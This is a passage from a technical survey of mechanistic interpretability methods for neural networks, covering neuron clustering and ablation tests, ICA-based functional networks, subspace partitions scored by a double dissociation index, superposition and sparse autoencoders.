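Here h is the neuron's activation, and the derivative is the rate at which the log-probability of ŷ changes as h changes. The product estimates how much switching the neuron off would change that log-probability. Such scores are a form of soft attribution. In each layer, the researchers keep only the five neurons with the highest scores. As a check, they looked for neurons in layer 18 that earlier work had tied to arithmetic. The top 40 neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 tied to addition and 14 of the 15 tied to questions about weekdays.

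The next step is to build a graph linking neurons that often appear in these lists together. Raw counts would be misleading, because neurons that are on many lists will often coincide by chance. Suppose that in a million prompts two neurons are on 10,000 lists each. They would appear together by chance about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 10, so 200 joint appearances is about ten standard deviations above chance. Two neurons on 100,000 lists each would coincide about 10,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 100, so 10,100 joint appearances is only about one standard deviation above chance. Shilov and colleagues weight each edge by this number of standard deviations, the z-score, and drop edges below 8. The graph covers the first 30 layers, which contain about 430,000 MLP neurons.

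### Leiden clustering and the choice of resolution

To divide the graph into groups, Shilov and colleagues use a score called the constant Potts model. It rewards the edges inside groups and charges a fixed price γ, the resolution, for every pair of neurons in the same group:

score = Σ over groups [ total edge strength inside the group − γ × n(n − 1)/2 ],

where n is the number of neurons in the group. Take two groups of four neurons with a total edge strength of 800 between them. Merging them creates 16 new pairs. At γ = 32 the merger gains 800 and costs 512, so it raises the score. At γ = 64 it costs 1,024, and the groups stay apart. A higher resolution therefore gives smaller and denser groups.

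Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, introduced this score to correct a fault in modularity, which can merge small groups merely because the whole graph is large. This fault matters a great deal when looking for six neurons among 430,000. Their example is a ring of tightly connected groups, each joined to the next by one edge. If the groups have five nodes, modularity merges neighbouring groups once the ring has more than 22 groups. The constant Potts model merges them only if γ is below 1/25, whatever the length of the ring.

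The search for the best division uses the Leiden algorithm, which Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) presented in *From Louvain to Leiden*. It starts with every node alone and moves single nodes between groups when this raises the score. It then checks each group for better-connected subgroups, treats each subgroup as one node, and repeats the process. Leiden guarantees that every group is connected. The older Louvain algorithm does not, because it has no step for finding subgroups. Moving one node can cut the only link between two halves of a group, and Louvain may then never separate them. In the tests, up to 16% of Louvain's groups were disconnected in this way.

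The researcher has to choose the resolution, and there may be no single resolution that suits every group. *Quality, Stability, and Selection* (2026) looked for resolutions at which the constant Potts model scores a graph's reference groups at least as highly as merged or split versions of them. In the harder of two tests, such a resolution existed for 74 of 90 artificial graphs, but for none of ten graphs drawn from DBLP, a database of publications.

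Shilov and colleagues ran Leiden at six resolutions from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the results. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which are among the most important on more than 20% of prompts, and discarded groups of more than 128 neurons. Each run produces a hard partition, but a neuron can be in different groups in different runs.

### Three ablation tests

Neurons that appear together may not have a joint effect, so Shilov and colleagues ablated the groups on another ten million prompts and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are unchanged and grows as they differ more. All ablations set activations to zero at the last position, in a chosen subset of the layers that contain the group's neurons.

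| Test | MLP neurons ablated in the chosen layers | Divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group's neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

The layer necessity test matters because any group in a layer will look sufficient for a prompt if the model hardly needs that layer. A group explains a prompt only if it passes all three tests with the same layers.

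A group that passes is "sufficient" only to replace the MLP neurons in the chosen layers, because the attention heads and all the other layers keep working. If two of 32 layers are chosen, the group accounts for a small share of the computation behind the prediction.

### How many predictions the groups explain

At least one group explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts. The figure fell to 8.7% when Shilov and colleagues required a single group to explain at least four layers, and to 3.3% when they required twelve. The best single resolution, 256, reached 5.7%, so pooling resolutions added about 4.6 percentage points. Eight more resolutions would have raised the total only from 10.28% to 10.37%. Groups of at most 16 neurons explained at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

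As a random baseline, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups within each layer in a smaller run on one million prompts, keeping each group's size and the layers it covered. The shuffled groups explained 2.9% of prompts and the real ones 9.9%. One reason shuffled groups can succeed is that a neuron that can explain a layer by itself may still do so when moved to another group. The difference of seven percentage points is therefore a better estimate of what the grouping contributes than the full 10%. The baseline applies only to the one-layer criterion, so it does not show how often chance would produce explanations of four or twelve layers.

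The same run compared ways of choosing the important neurons. Picking them by the size of their activation alone gave 2.7% coverage, slightly below the shuffled groups. Using the derivative alone gave 6.3%, and using the product of the two gave the full 9.9%. These results count against grouping neurons purely by activity, as Yu and colleagues do, at least when the aim is to find small groups that control the next token. They also fit the earlier finding on MNIST that neurons with similar inputs often have different effects.

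A language model sorted 5,281 of the groups by function. It classed 42% as completing common phrases, such as "each other", and another 20% as suppressing particular words. Grammar made up only 3% of the groups but 15% of the explained prompts. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic, copying and factual recall, made up 4% of the groups and 3% of the explained prompts. Shilov and colleagues warn that these labels may be inaccurate. Even so, most of the groups the method finds handle local, frequent patterns, not the broad capabilities that a developer would want to locate for safety reasons.

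### Redundancy in the "an" group

One group of six neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, promotes words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicts "essential" with a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, its top prediction is "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed its tests on them. Ablating the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four always-on neurons, while ablating the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, gave 0.053. Ablating everything but the always-on neurons gave 3.15, less than ablating the six alone. This may be because other neurons in these layers push the prediction towards different words when nothing counteracts them. Predictions hardly changed on a few prompts, such as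 "to give you an", where the model can predict "example" from the familiar phrase.

The researchers then took 100 prompts on which the group passed. They tried all 64 on/off combinations of the six, keeping the always-on neurons on and the other MLP neurons in the six layers off.

| Members of the group left on | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
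| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron recovers most of the behaviour by itself, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another. Ablating only the strongest neuron would therefore not remove the behaviour, and a researcher who ablated the six one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, just as single ablations missed the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

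The three tests support the claim that these six neurons control the behaviour together, but because of this redundancy they can't establish that the group has exactly these members. If the clustering had put any one of the six elsewhere, the remaining five would have preserved the prediction just as well. Even the pair in layers 5 and 14 alone is well within the limit for sufficiency.

Another group contains seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 that help the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Ablating only one of them, in layer 23, raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so wrongly leaving that neuron out of the group could lose the whole behaviour. Both groups pass the same tests of necessity and sufficiency, so these tests do not distinguish a function that depends on one neuron from one that is spread over several.

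### What groups without overlap can miss

Shilov and colleagues list the lack of overlap between groups as a limitation of their method. A neuron may take part in several mechanisms, but Leiden assigns it to only one group at each resolution. They write that this can split up neurons that work together, or place a shared neuron in only one of the groups it belongs with. Pooling the six resolutions only partly solves this. If a neuron belongs with two unrelated groups, the pooled results show this only when different resolutions happen to place it with different groups, or when a low resolution merges the two groups.

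They also caution against drawing conclusions from a missing group. The data may contain too few relevant prompts, the scores may select the wrong neurons, or the clustering may fail to group the right ones. Because the method examines only the last position in a prompt, it would miss a mechanism in which some neurons process the numbers in "2+5=" as they appear and others add them at the end.

Groups can overlap if we group the links between neurons instead of the neurons themselves. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) describes such methods for brain networks. Each link goes into one group, and a node belongs to every group that contains one of its links. A neuron could then share one group with the "an" neurons and another with the copying neurons. Other methods give each node a "fuzzy" membership in each group, between 0 and 1.

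### Overlapping maps from independent component analysis

Independent component analysis, or ICA, starts from graded memberships. Neuroscientists use it on brain scans, where the signal at each place is a mixture of several processes. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied it to GPT-2 and two larger language models. They record each neuron's output over many tokens and write the recordings as

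X = A × S.

S contains a small number of underlying signals, which the algorithm makes as statistically independent as possible. A contains how strongly each signal contributes to each neuron. These strengths form a map for each signal, with one number per neuron, and the same neuron can have large numbers in several maps.

The researchers form groups by discarding the numbers below a cut-off. The amount of overlap depends on this cut-off, as in the invented four-neuron network, and ICA doesn't supply it. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) use such groups to detect whether one model derives from another. They extract 64 maps per model and apply a fixed cut-off taken from brain imaging.

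Independent maps can also overlap. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) uses a variant of ICA that makes the maps, rather than the signals, independent of each other. If two independent maps each select 10% of the neurons, about 1% of all neurons should be in both.

The units also differ from those of Yu and of Shilov. The 2025 study of GPT-2 uses "neurons" to mean the 9,216 numbers that the MLPs add to the residual stream, not the activations inside the MLPs. Its ablations show that some of the resulting groups matter. GPT-2 sorted news articles by topic with 86% accuracy. Ablating one group of 36 units lowered this to 57%, while ablating another group of 37 left it at 85%. Ablating all ten groups, less than 2% of the units, lowered accuracy to 56%, while ablating a random 15% of units had almost no effect. Keeping only the 86 units in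 the ten groups was not enough to preserve accuracy, which fell to 68%. With 128 groups, keeping only their 830 units gave 85%.

These results are clearer about which units are important than about what those units do. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating ten groups reduced the score to zero on five of seven tasks and nearly to zero on the other two, because the model could no longer produce coherent text. Such broad damage is not evidence that a group has a particular function. The groups also recurred less often in larger models. Liu and colleagues extracted ten reference groups from one set of texts and looked for similar groups in 100 new samples of each of four kinds of text. They counted a match when the shared units made up more than 20% of all the distinct units in the two groups. GPT-2 gave 2,716 matches, but ChatGLM3-6B gave only 19. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide functions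 more finely, so that ten components are too few, but the counts are equally compatible with the larger model having few stable groups of this kind.

Results based on attribution scores depend on the cut-off in the same way. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the highest-scoring neurons for each of many tasks in six models, then compared how much these sets overlapped for tasks from the same domain and for tasks from different domains. When the sets contained the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap was 5.4 times as high within domains as across them. With the top 5%, it was only 1.4 times as high. Some of this decline is arithmetic, because larger sets drawn from the same neurons must overlap more. Overlap was higher within domains by a statistically significant margin at every cut-off, which supports some specialisation by domain. However, how separate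 the domains appear depends heavily on how many weakly involved neurons the researcher includes.

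## Dividing the activation space instead of the neurons

Grouping neurons, whether by their weights, their activity or their influence on the output, can separate two functions only if each has neurons largely to itself. Suppose instead that two neurons carry two quantities, a and b, along the diagonals, as in the earlier example of two features:

neuron 1 = (a + b)/√2, neuron 2 = (a − b)/√2.

A later layer can read a by adding the two activations, and b by subtracting neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's, dividing by √2 in each case. Ablating neuron 2 turns the reading of a into (a + b)/2, and ablating neuron 1 turns it into (a − b)/2. If a is 6 and b is 2, ablating neuron 2 changes both readings to 4, while ablating neuron 1 changes the reading of a to 2 and the reading of b to −2. Each ablation distorts both readings, so neither neuron can be assigned to a alone or b alone.

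Rotating the axes by 45° aligns one axis with a and the other with b. Setting the coordinate for a to zero and rotating back then removes a and leaves b unchanged. A hard partition can therefore work on directions even when it fails on neurons.

A rotation cannot always separate two variables. If neuron 1 = a + b and neuron 2 = b, then a lies along the first neuron's axis and b lies along the diagonal. These directions are 45° apart, and rotated axes always stay perpendicular, so no rotation can align one axis with each. The coordinates (neuron 1 − neuron 2) and (neuron 2) do separate a and b, but switching to them stretches and skews the space.

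### Three kinds of map

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn these cases into a hierarchy. They multiply a layer's activations h by a matrix Q and split the new coordinates into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_res).

Block A is for one function, block B is for another, and the residual block holds everything else. Without a residual block, every direction would have to belong to A or B, including those unrelated to either function. The three kinds of map differ in the constraints they place on Q.

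- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons and the result is an ordinary hard partition.
- A rotation (mirror images included) keeps all lengths and angles.
- A bounded invertible map may also stretch and skew the space, up to a limit on its condition number, which is the ratio between the most and the least it stretches any vector.

Every permutation is a rotation in this sense, and every rotation is an invertible map with a condition number of 1. The skewed map in the last example has a condition number of about 2.6. The closer two directions are to parallel, the higher the condition number of the map needed to separate them, and the more that map magnifies small differences in activation. The most restricted kind of map that separates the two functions shows how the network arranges them.

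The researcher chooses the two functions and trains Q to separate them. For networks with explicit tasks, Saha and colleagues trained Q together with two linear readouts. One had to produce the answers to task A from block A alone, and the other had to produce the answers to task B from block B alone. For vision and language models, they used contrastive learning, which pulls matching examples together within a block and pushes others apart. In the content block, a photograph should lie close to a painted version of the same scene. In the style block, that painted version should lie close to a different scene painted in the same way.

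### The double dissociation index

To test a map, the researchers run the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step, and map the result back to neuron activations. They summarise the damage with a *double dissociation index*:

DDI = max( min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B), 0 ).

S_A is the accuracy that task A loses when block A is off, and C_A is the accuracy it loses when block B is off. S_B and C_B are the corresponding losses for task B, with the blocks swapped. The index is positive only if each intended loss (S_A and S_B) is larger than both unintended losses (C_A and C_B).

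One experiment used ten recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at each time step. Each had 256 neurons with the tanh function, which squashes activations to between −1 and 1. The networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, plus a signal telling them which of the two to report. Ablation after training an invertible map gave these average accuracies:

| Block ablated | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
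|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended loss is 31.4 percentage points and the larger unintended loss is 3.6, so the index is about 0.28. This is fairly high, because guessing gets half of these two-way choices right and the index could therefore hardly exceed 0.37. Permutations and rotations scored close to zero at every block size tried, from 2 to 50 dimensions, so these networks resemble the skewed example.

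The last row shows that motion is not computed only in the motion block. Ablating the residual lowers performance on each task by about 15 points, and the index does not include this loss. In the invented four-neuron network, neurons 1 and 3 would have an index of 0.75, although neither function is confined to its neuron. A high index shows that two ablations have different effects, but not that each function is confined to one part of the network.

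### Recurrent networks with several tasks

The main experiment revisited networks trained on 11 tasks at once. In one task, Anti, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another, DM1, it must report the stronger of two stimuli. Earlier researchers had found groups of specialised neurons in networks that used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, but not in networks that used tanh. Saha and colleagues reproduced this difference. In softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied more than three times as much during either Anti or DM1 as during the other, compared with 30% in tanh networks.

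| How the activations were divided | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by which task they vary with | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best permutation found | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Individual neurons were already good units for dividing the softplus networks. In the tanh networks, even a search over assignments of neurons revealed almost no dissociation, while rotating the activation space revealed a clear double dissociation. A researcher who studied only single neurons would have wrongly concluded that these two tasks could not be disrupted separately.

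The more flexible maps scored higher partly because of how they were trained. Saha and colleagues started each rotation from the neuron ranking and each invertible map from a trained rotation. They measured the selective losses of accuracy every 100 rounds of training and kept the version with the largest. A more flexible map was therefore unlikely to do much worse than the map it started from. The size of the increase from 0.08 to 0.37 is better evidence than the order of the scores.

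The result also depends on the pair of tasks. Anti and DM1 share no computation. When the researchers paired DM1 with a version that adds a delay, or with one that adds a distracting second input, the best index over all the invertible maps they tried was about 0.05 in softplus networks and almost zero in tanh networks. A dangerous capability may well resemble these pairs more than Anti and DM1, since it probably shares much of its computation with ordinary skills.

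### Vision and language models

According to the paper's abstract, content separates from style, and syntax from semantics, "under subspace ablation", but the experiments on vision and language models measured retrieval. Saha and colleagues took an image or sentence, found its nearest neighbours using the coordinates of one block, and checked what the neighbours had in common with it. In the discussion, they list behavioural tests, such as removing the content block and measuring object recognition, as a next step.

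The vision test used 100 scenes, each rendered in 100 styles. With invertible maps on Swin-Base, an image transformer, neighbours in the style block shared a style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content block, and neighbours in the content block shared content 5.3 times as often as neighbours in the style block. Rotations gave ratios of 7.2 and 2.6, and permutations gave 1.1 and 1.0, which is almost no separation. Most of the other designs followed the same pattern. The exception was the ResNet family, where no ratio exceeded 1.3 even with invertible maps.

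For language, each of 627 sentences had 70 paraphrases and 70 sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. A score of 0 means the two blocks worked equally well for finding a match, and a score of 1 means only the intended block ever worked. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, permutations scored 0 for both syntax and semantics, rotations scored 0.85 for syntax and 0.48 for semantics, and invertible maps scored 0.95 and 0.79.

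Retrieval shows what information someone can read from a block, but not whether the network uses it. For comparison, Saha and colleagues used regression in the motion and colour networks to find the single direction that best predicted each variable. The directions for motion and colour explained 77% and 76% of the variance, and the direction for the signal about which to report explained over 99.9%, yet ablating any one of them changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. In the language models, retrieval is even less direct evidence of what the network uses, because the researchers averaged activations over all the tokens of a sentence, and these models do not use that average to predict the next token.

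The style block was also better at predicting brain scans of early visual areas, while the content block was better for later areas involved in recognising objects. This supports the view that the blocks hold different information, but, like retrieval, it does not test the network's own computation.

### Whether the training creates the separation

A sufficiently flexible map trained to separate two chosen functions might succeed on any network, so Saha and colleagues tested for this in several ways. For each motion and colour network, they built 100 maps that stretched the space as much as the trained map did, but in random directions. The random maps averaged an index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the trained maps. Maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. In Swin-Base, shuffled content and style labels gave ratios close to 1.

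They also tried to separate the exact content of a picture of a digit from which digit it shows. This is impossible, and the method failed, as it should. Along with the failures on related tasks, this makes it unlikely that flexibility alone produced the dissociations. These controls don't show that the network itself treats the two blocks as separate, nor do they rule out that another choice of functions would give an equally good division that cuts across this one.

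Testing on held-out data guards against a map that merely fits its training examples, but not against a bias in what the training rewards. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied interchange interventions, which replace part of a model's state with the value it takes on another input. They trained single directions so that swapping only that direction would produce the other input's answer. At 16,489 of 18,221 places in six small language models, swapping the learned direction changed the output significantly more than swapping the whole state. In tests on the last state before the output, the excess generally persisted on held-out examples of the same kind. Most of it disappeared when they changed the objective to match the effect of the whole swap instead of rewarding ever larger effects.

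These measurements come from swaps, so the numbers don't apply to ablation. But choosing the version of a map with the largest selective losses also favours large effects, and may have raised the index in the recurrent networks.

An intervention can produce an effect through a pathway that the network was not using. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrated this for swaps, but it can happen with ablation too. Suppose neuron 1 has activation x, neuron 2 is always 0, and the output depends only on neuron 2. Removing the component along the diagonal changes the activations from (x, 0) to (x/2, −x/2). The output now receives −x/2 instead of 0, so the ablation changes the behaviour even though neither neuron was contributing to it. Setting both neurons to zero would have changed nothing, so also ablating the larger space spanned by both neurons can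 expose the problem.

### Double dissociations without modules

A more basic objection comes from neuropsychology. In "Double dissociation without modularity" (1995), the psychologist David Plaut damaged copies of a neural network trained to read and obtained opposite deficits in different copies. Plaut and Shallice had trained the network in *Deep dyslexia* (1993) on 20 concrete words, such as "tart", and 20 abstract words, such as "tact". One pathway leads from letters through hidden units to semantic features. A loop through "clean-up" units pushes an imperfect pattern of features towards the nearest learned meaning. The network uses both the pathway and the loop for concrete and abstract words alike.

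| Connections removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to hidden units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of those from semantic features to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

Plaut and Shallice attribute the pattern to how rich the words' meanings are. Concrete words have 18.2 semantic features on average and abstract words have 4.7. Abstract words therefore engage the clean-up units only weakly and depend more on the direct pathway. When that pathway is damaged, the clean-up units can often still recover concrete words. Both kinds of word use the same parts of the network, but rely on them to different degrees.

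Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that the two sites clearly contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so the dispute is mostly about whether to call them modules. He adds that many double dissociations in small networks are artefacts of single neurons acting as modules, and that these dissociations disappear when the network has many more hidden neurons than it needs. However, he produced a double dissociation in a fully distributed network that learned to map binary patterns to one another. He did this by balancing how often each kind of pattern appeared in training against how regular its mapping was.

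Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, removed the separate pathways as far as they could. Their network connected letters directly to semantic features, which were also connected to one another. They made 100 damaged copies by deleting random connections between letters and features. At every level of damage, most copies did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete ones. This pattern counts as a double dissociation by a common clinical standard, which requires only a pair of patients with opposite, disproportionate deficits.

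The index used by Saha and colleagues is stricter. If the intact reading network gets every word right, the two lesions in the table score only 0.14, because each also does serious damage to the other kind of word. The random maps directly address the result from Malharin and colleagues, since they show how large an index random damage produces, and none of them produced an index close to that of the trained maps. Neither the stricter index nor the random maps refute Plaut's point that two functions can share a resource and still depend on it so differently that well-chosen ablations separate them. The losses from ablating the residual show that motion and colour do share something.

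Chater, who worked with Bullinaria on these networks, concludes that double dissociation can't serve as a general rule for discovering modules. He argues that lesion data are still useful, because even a single dissociation can rule out theories that can't reproduce it. On that view, the results for tanh networks rule out the theory that Anti and DM1 depend on the same directions to the same degree, but they don't show how much else the two tasks share.

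### What the maps assume

Dividing the activation space linearly assumes that each function occupies a linear subspace, a flat set of directions through the origin. A network could instead store one quantity as the length r of a vector and another as its angle θ. Two neurons would then carry r cos θ and r sin θ, and removing any direction would disturb both quantities. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets may encode style in a form that linear maps do not separate well, which would explain why those models were the exception.

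The number of functions is also limited, because the blocks cannot have more dimensions in total than the layer has neurons. In the motion and colour networks, the index levelled off at about 15 to 20 dimensions per block. At 15 dimensions per block, a layer of 256 neurons has room for 17 functions and no residual. In Swin-Base, selectivity stayed high only while neither block took up more than about 40% of the dimensions.

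Saha and colleagues divided each network between only two functions at a time and left larger divisions as an open question. A map that separates function A from function B may place A in a different subspace than a map that separates A from function C, so separating functions in pairs might not produce a single partition of the whole layer. Under superposition, neither a rotation nor any other invertible map can give each feature its own axis.

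## Overlapping feature dictionaries

When features are in superposition, no partition of a layer's neurons or of its activation space can give each feature its own part. Researchers instead learn a dictionary, a long list of directions that overlap and share neurons.

### Three features in two neurons

In an example from Shi and colleagues, three features have strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, which are never negative. Their directions are 120° apart in the plane formed by the two neurons. If feature 1 lies along the axis of neuron 1, the activations are

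neuron 1 = f₁ − f₂/2 − f₃/2, neuron 2 = (√3/2)(f₂ − f₃).

A later layer can read a feature by weighting the two activations according to the feature's direction and adding them. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5. A ReLU can set the negative readings to zero, so the later layer recovers all three strengths exactly.

Recovery fails when features are active at the same time. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, each has a reading of only 0.5. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and both neurons are at zero, as they are when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell these two cases apart.

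Removing a feature is harder than reading it. Suppose only feature 2 is active, at strength 1, and a researcher tries to remove feature 1 by projecting out its direction, which means deleting the part of the activations that lies along it. Ideally this would change nothing, because feature 1 is absent.

| Edit | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
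| None | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Project out feature 1's direction | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Ablate neuron 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When feature 2 or feature 3 is active alone, the projection cuts its reading to 0.75, because part of the feature lies along the deleted direction. Ablating neuron 1 has the same effect, since feature 1 lies along that neuron's axis. Ablating neuron 2 is worse, because the later layer can no longer distinguish feature 2 from feature 3. A researcher can list and read the three features separately, but deleting any one feature's direction weakens the other two.

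The damage is smaller in larger spaces. Projecting out one direction reduces another feature's reading by a fraction equal to the squared cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.25 here. If 16,000 features were spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, projecting out one would reduce the others' readings by about 0.1% on average, but projecting out 100 independent feature directions would reduce the remaining readings by more than 9% on average. A capability that involves many features would therefore be hard to remove this way without weakening other features.

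The researcher could instead subtract only as much of feature 1 as the decoder reads. If only feature 2 is active, the decoder's reading of feature 1 is zero after the threshold, so nothing is subtracted and feature 2 stays intact. If both are active at strength 1, the decoder reads feature 1 at 0.5, and subtracting that amount leaves half of feature 1 in the activations. The decoder's new reading of feature 1 is zero, so a researcher who checked with the same decoder would wrongly conclude that the removal was complete.

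### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network, nobody knows the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns candidate directions from a large sample of activations. It turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers z, the code, and then tries to rebuild h from it:

z = σ(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c.

The encoder consists of the weights U, the constants b and a nonlinear function σ, often a ReLU. The decoder multiplies each number in the code by its own column of D, adds the results and adds a constant vector c. Each column of D is a direction in activation space. A column and the matching row of U make up one dictionary entry, which researchers also call a latent. Training minimises

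‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z),

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and S(z) is a penalty on codes with many active entries. The number λ sets the balance between the two. A common choice for S is the sum of the absolute values in the code, but this also rewards making active entries weaker than they should be. TopK SAEs avoid the penalty by keeping the k largest entries and setting the others to zero, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each entry.

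For the three-feature network, an SAE can use the three directions as both the rows of U and the columns of D. It then reconstructs the activations perfectly when only one feature is active. When two features are active at strength 1, the code contains 0.5 for each, and ĥ is half of h.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors. They deliberately used a simple encoder. More powerful algorithms can search for the best sparse code for each vector. In the three-feature network, for instance, such an algorithm could recover two active features exactly if the third was known to be off. But the researchers worried that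 these algorithms might find features that the network's own layers could not read.

Bricken and colleagues had also tried to avoid the problem by training networks with very sparse activity, in some cases with only one active neuron at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons remained polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition, and they concluded that changing the architecture would not give fully interpretable neurons.

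### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network but not how the network computed them. A *transcoder* has the same form, but its input is the input of an MLP layer and its target is that layer's output. Its training loss is

‖MLP(x) − (Dσ(Ux + b) + c)‖² + λS(z).

Each entry in a transcoder detects one direction in the input and adds another to the output. Researchers can replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace how entries in one layer influence entries in later ones. In a cross-layer transcoder, an entry can also write directly to several later layers. The transcoder is a learned approximation of the MLP and may reach similar outputs by a different computation, whereas parameter decomposition splits the network's own weights.

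### What the reconstruction leaves out

The difference between h and ĥ is the reconstruction error. Researchers who trace circuits through SAEs often add this error back so that the network's behaviour stays the same, and include it in the circuit as a separate node. This node carries the part of the computation that no dictionary entry explains.

A capability could depend on this unexplained part. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error measures distance in activation space and does not directly measure whether someone could still predict a given property from the reconstruction. Suppose a layer's activations have a total variance of 1,000, and one direction with a variance of 1 determines whether the model answers a dangerous request. An SAE could omit that direction and still explain 99.9% of the variance. Omitting a feature that is active on one token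 in a million would also add little to the average error, however important the feature was on that token.

SAEs can also make the opposite mistake of devoting many entries to a direction that has little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 entries for a cluster around one high-variance direction, although ablating that direction after the first token barely changed the output. Another SAE, trained to preserve both the model's output and later activations, used only two entries for it. But SAEs trained only to preserve the output learned different entries with different random seeds, and their reconstructed activations could lead to the right output through different computations from the original model's.

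Chess allows a direct test of feature dictionaries because the position on the board is known. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on a transformer trained on records of chess games. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read named properties from the activations, scored 0.98 both at recognising properties of the board and at reconstructing the position. The best SAE dictionaries scored 0.48 and 0.85 respectively. The activations therefore contained information that the dictionaries did not isolate.

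A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct its input well even when its dictionary entries don't match the true features. In an artificial test with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, two kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the true directions had a close match in the dictionary. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the directions under the same conditions. But when some features occurred far more often than others, no type of SAE recovered more than 43%.

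### Whether another run finds the same features

If training produced a different dictionary each time, a claim about one entry might hold only for one training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the entries of two SAEs one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

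Training runs shared 30% of their features for an SAE with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% for an SAE with 32,000 features trained on the smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine training runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

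At least one of the unmatched entries was meaningful. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well. The closest entry in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the other SAE might have concluded that the model had no feature for these country names.

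Even a fixed dictionary may not determine a unique code. Suppose a dictionary for two neurons contains unit vectors along both neuron axes and both diagonals. The activations (2, 1) are then 2 along one axis plus 1 along the other, but also 3/√2 along one diagonal plus 1/√2 along the other. Both codes have two active entries and no error. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves more generally that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can satisfy the same limits on sparsity and error but produce different codes.

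### Dictionary size and feature splitting

The features in a dictionary also depend on its size. Bricken and colleagues found that a small SAE had a single feature for text in base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, this feature split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

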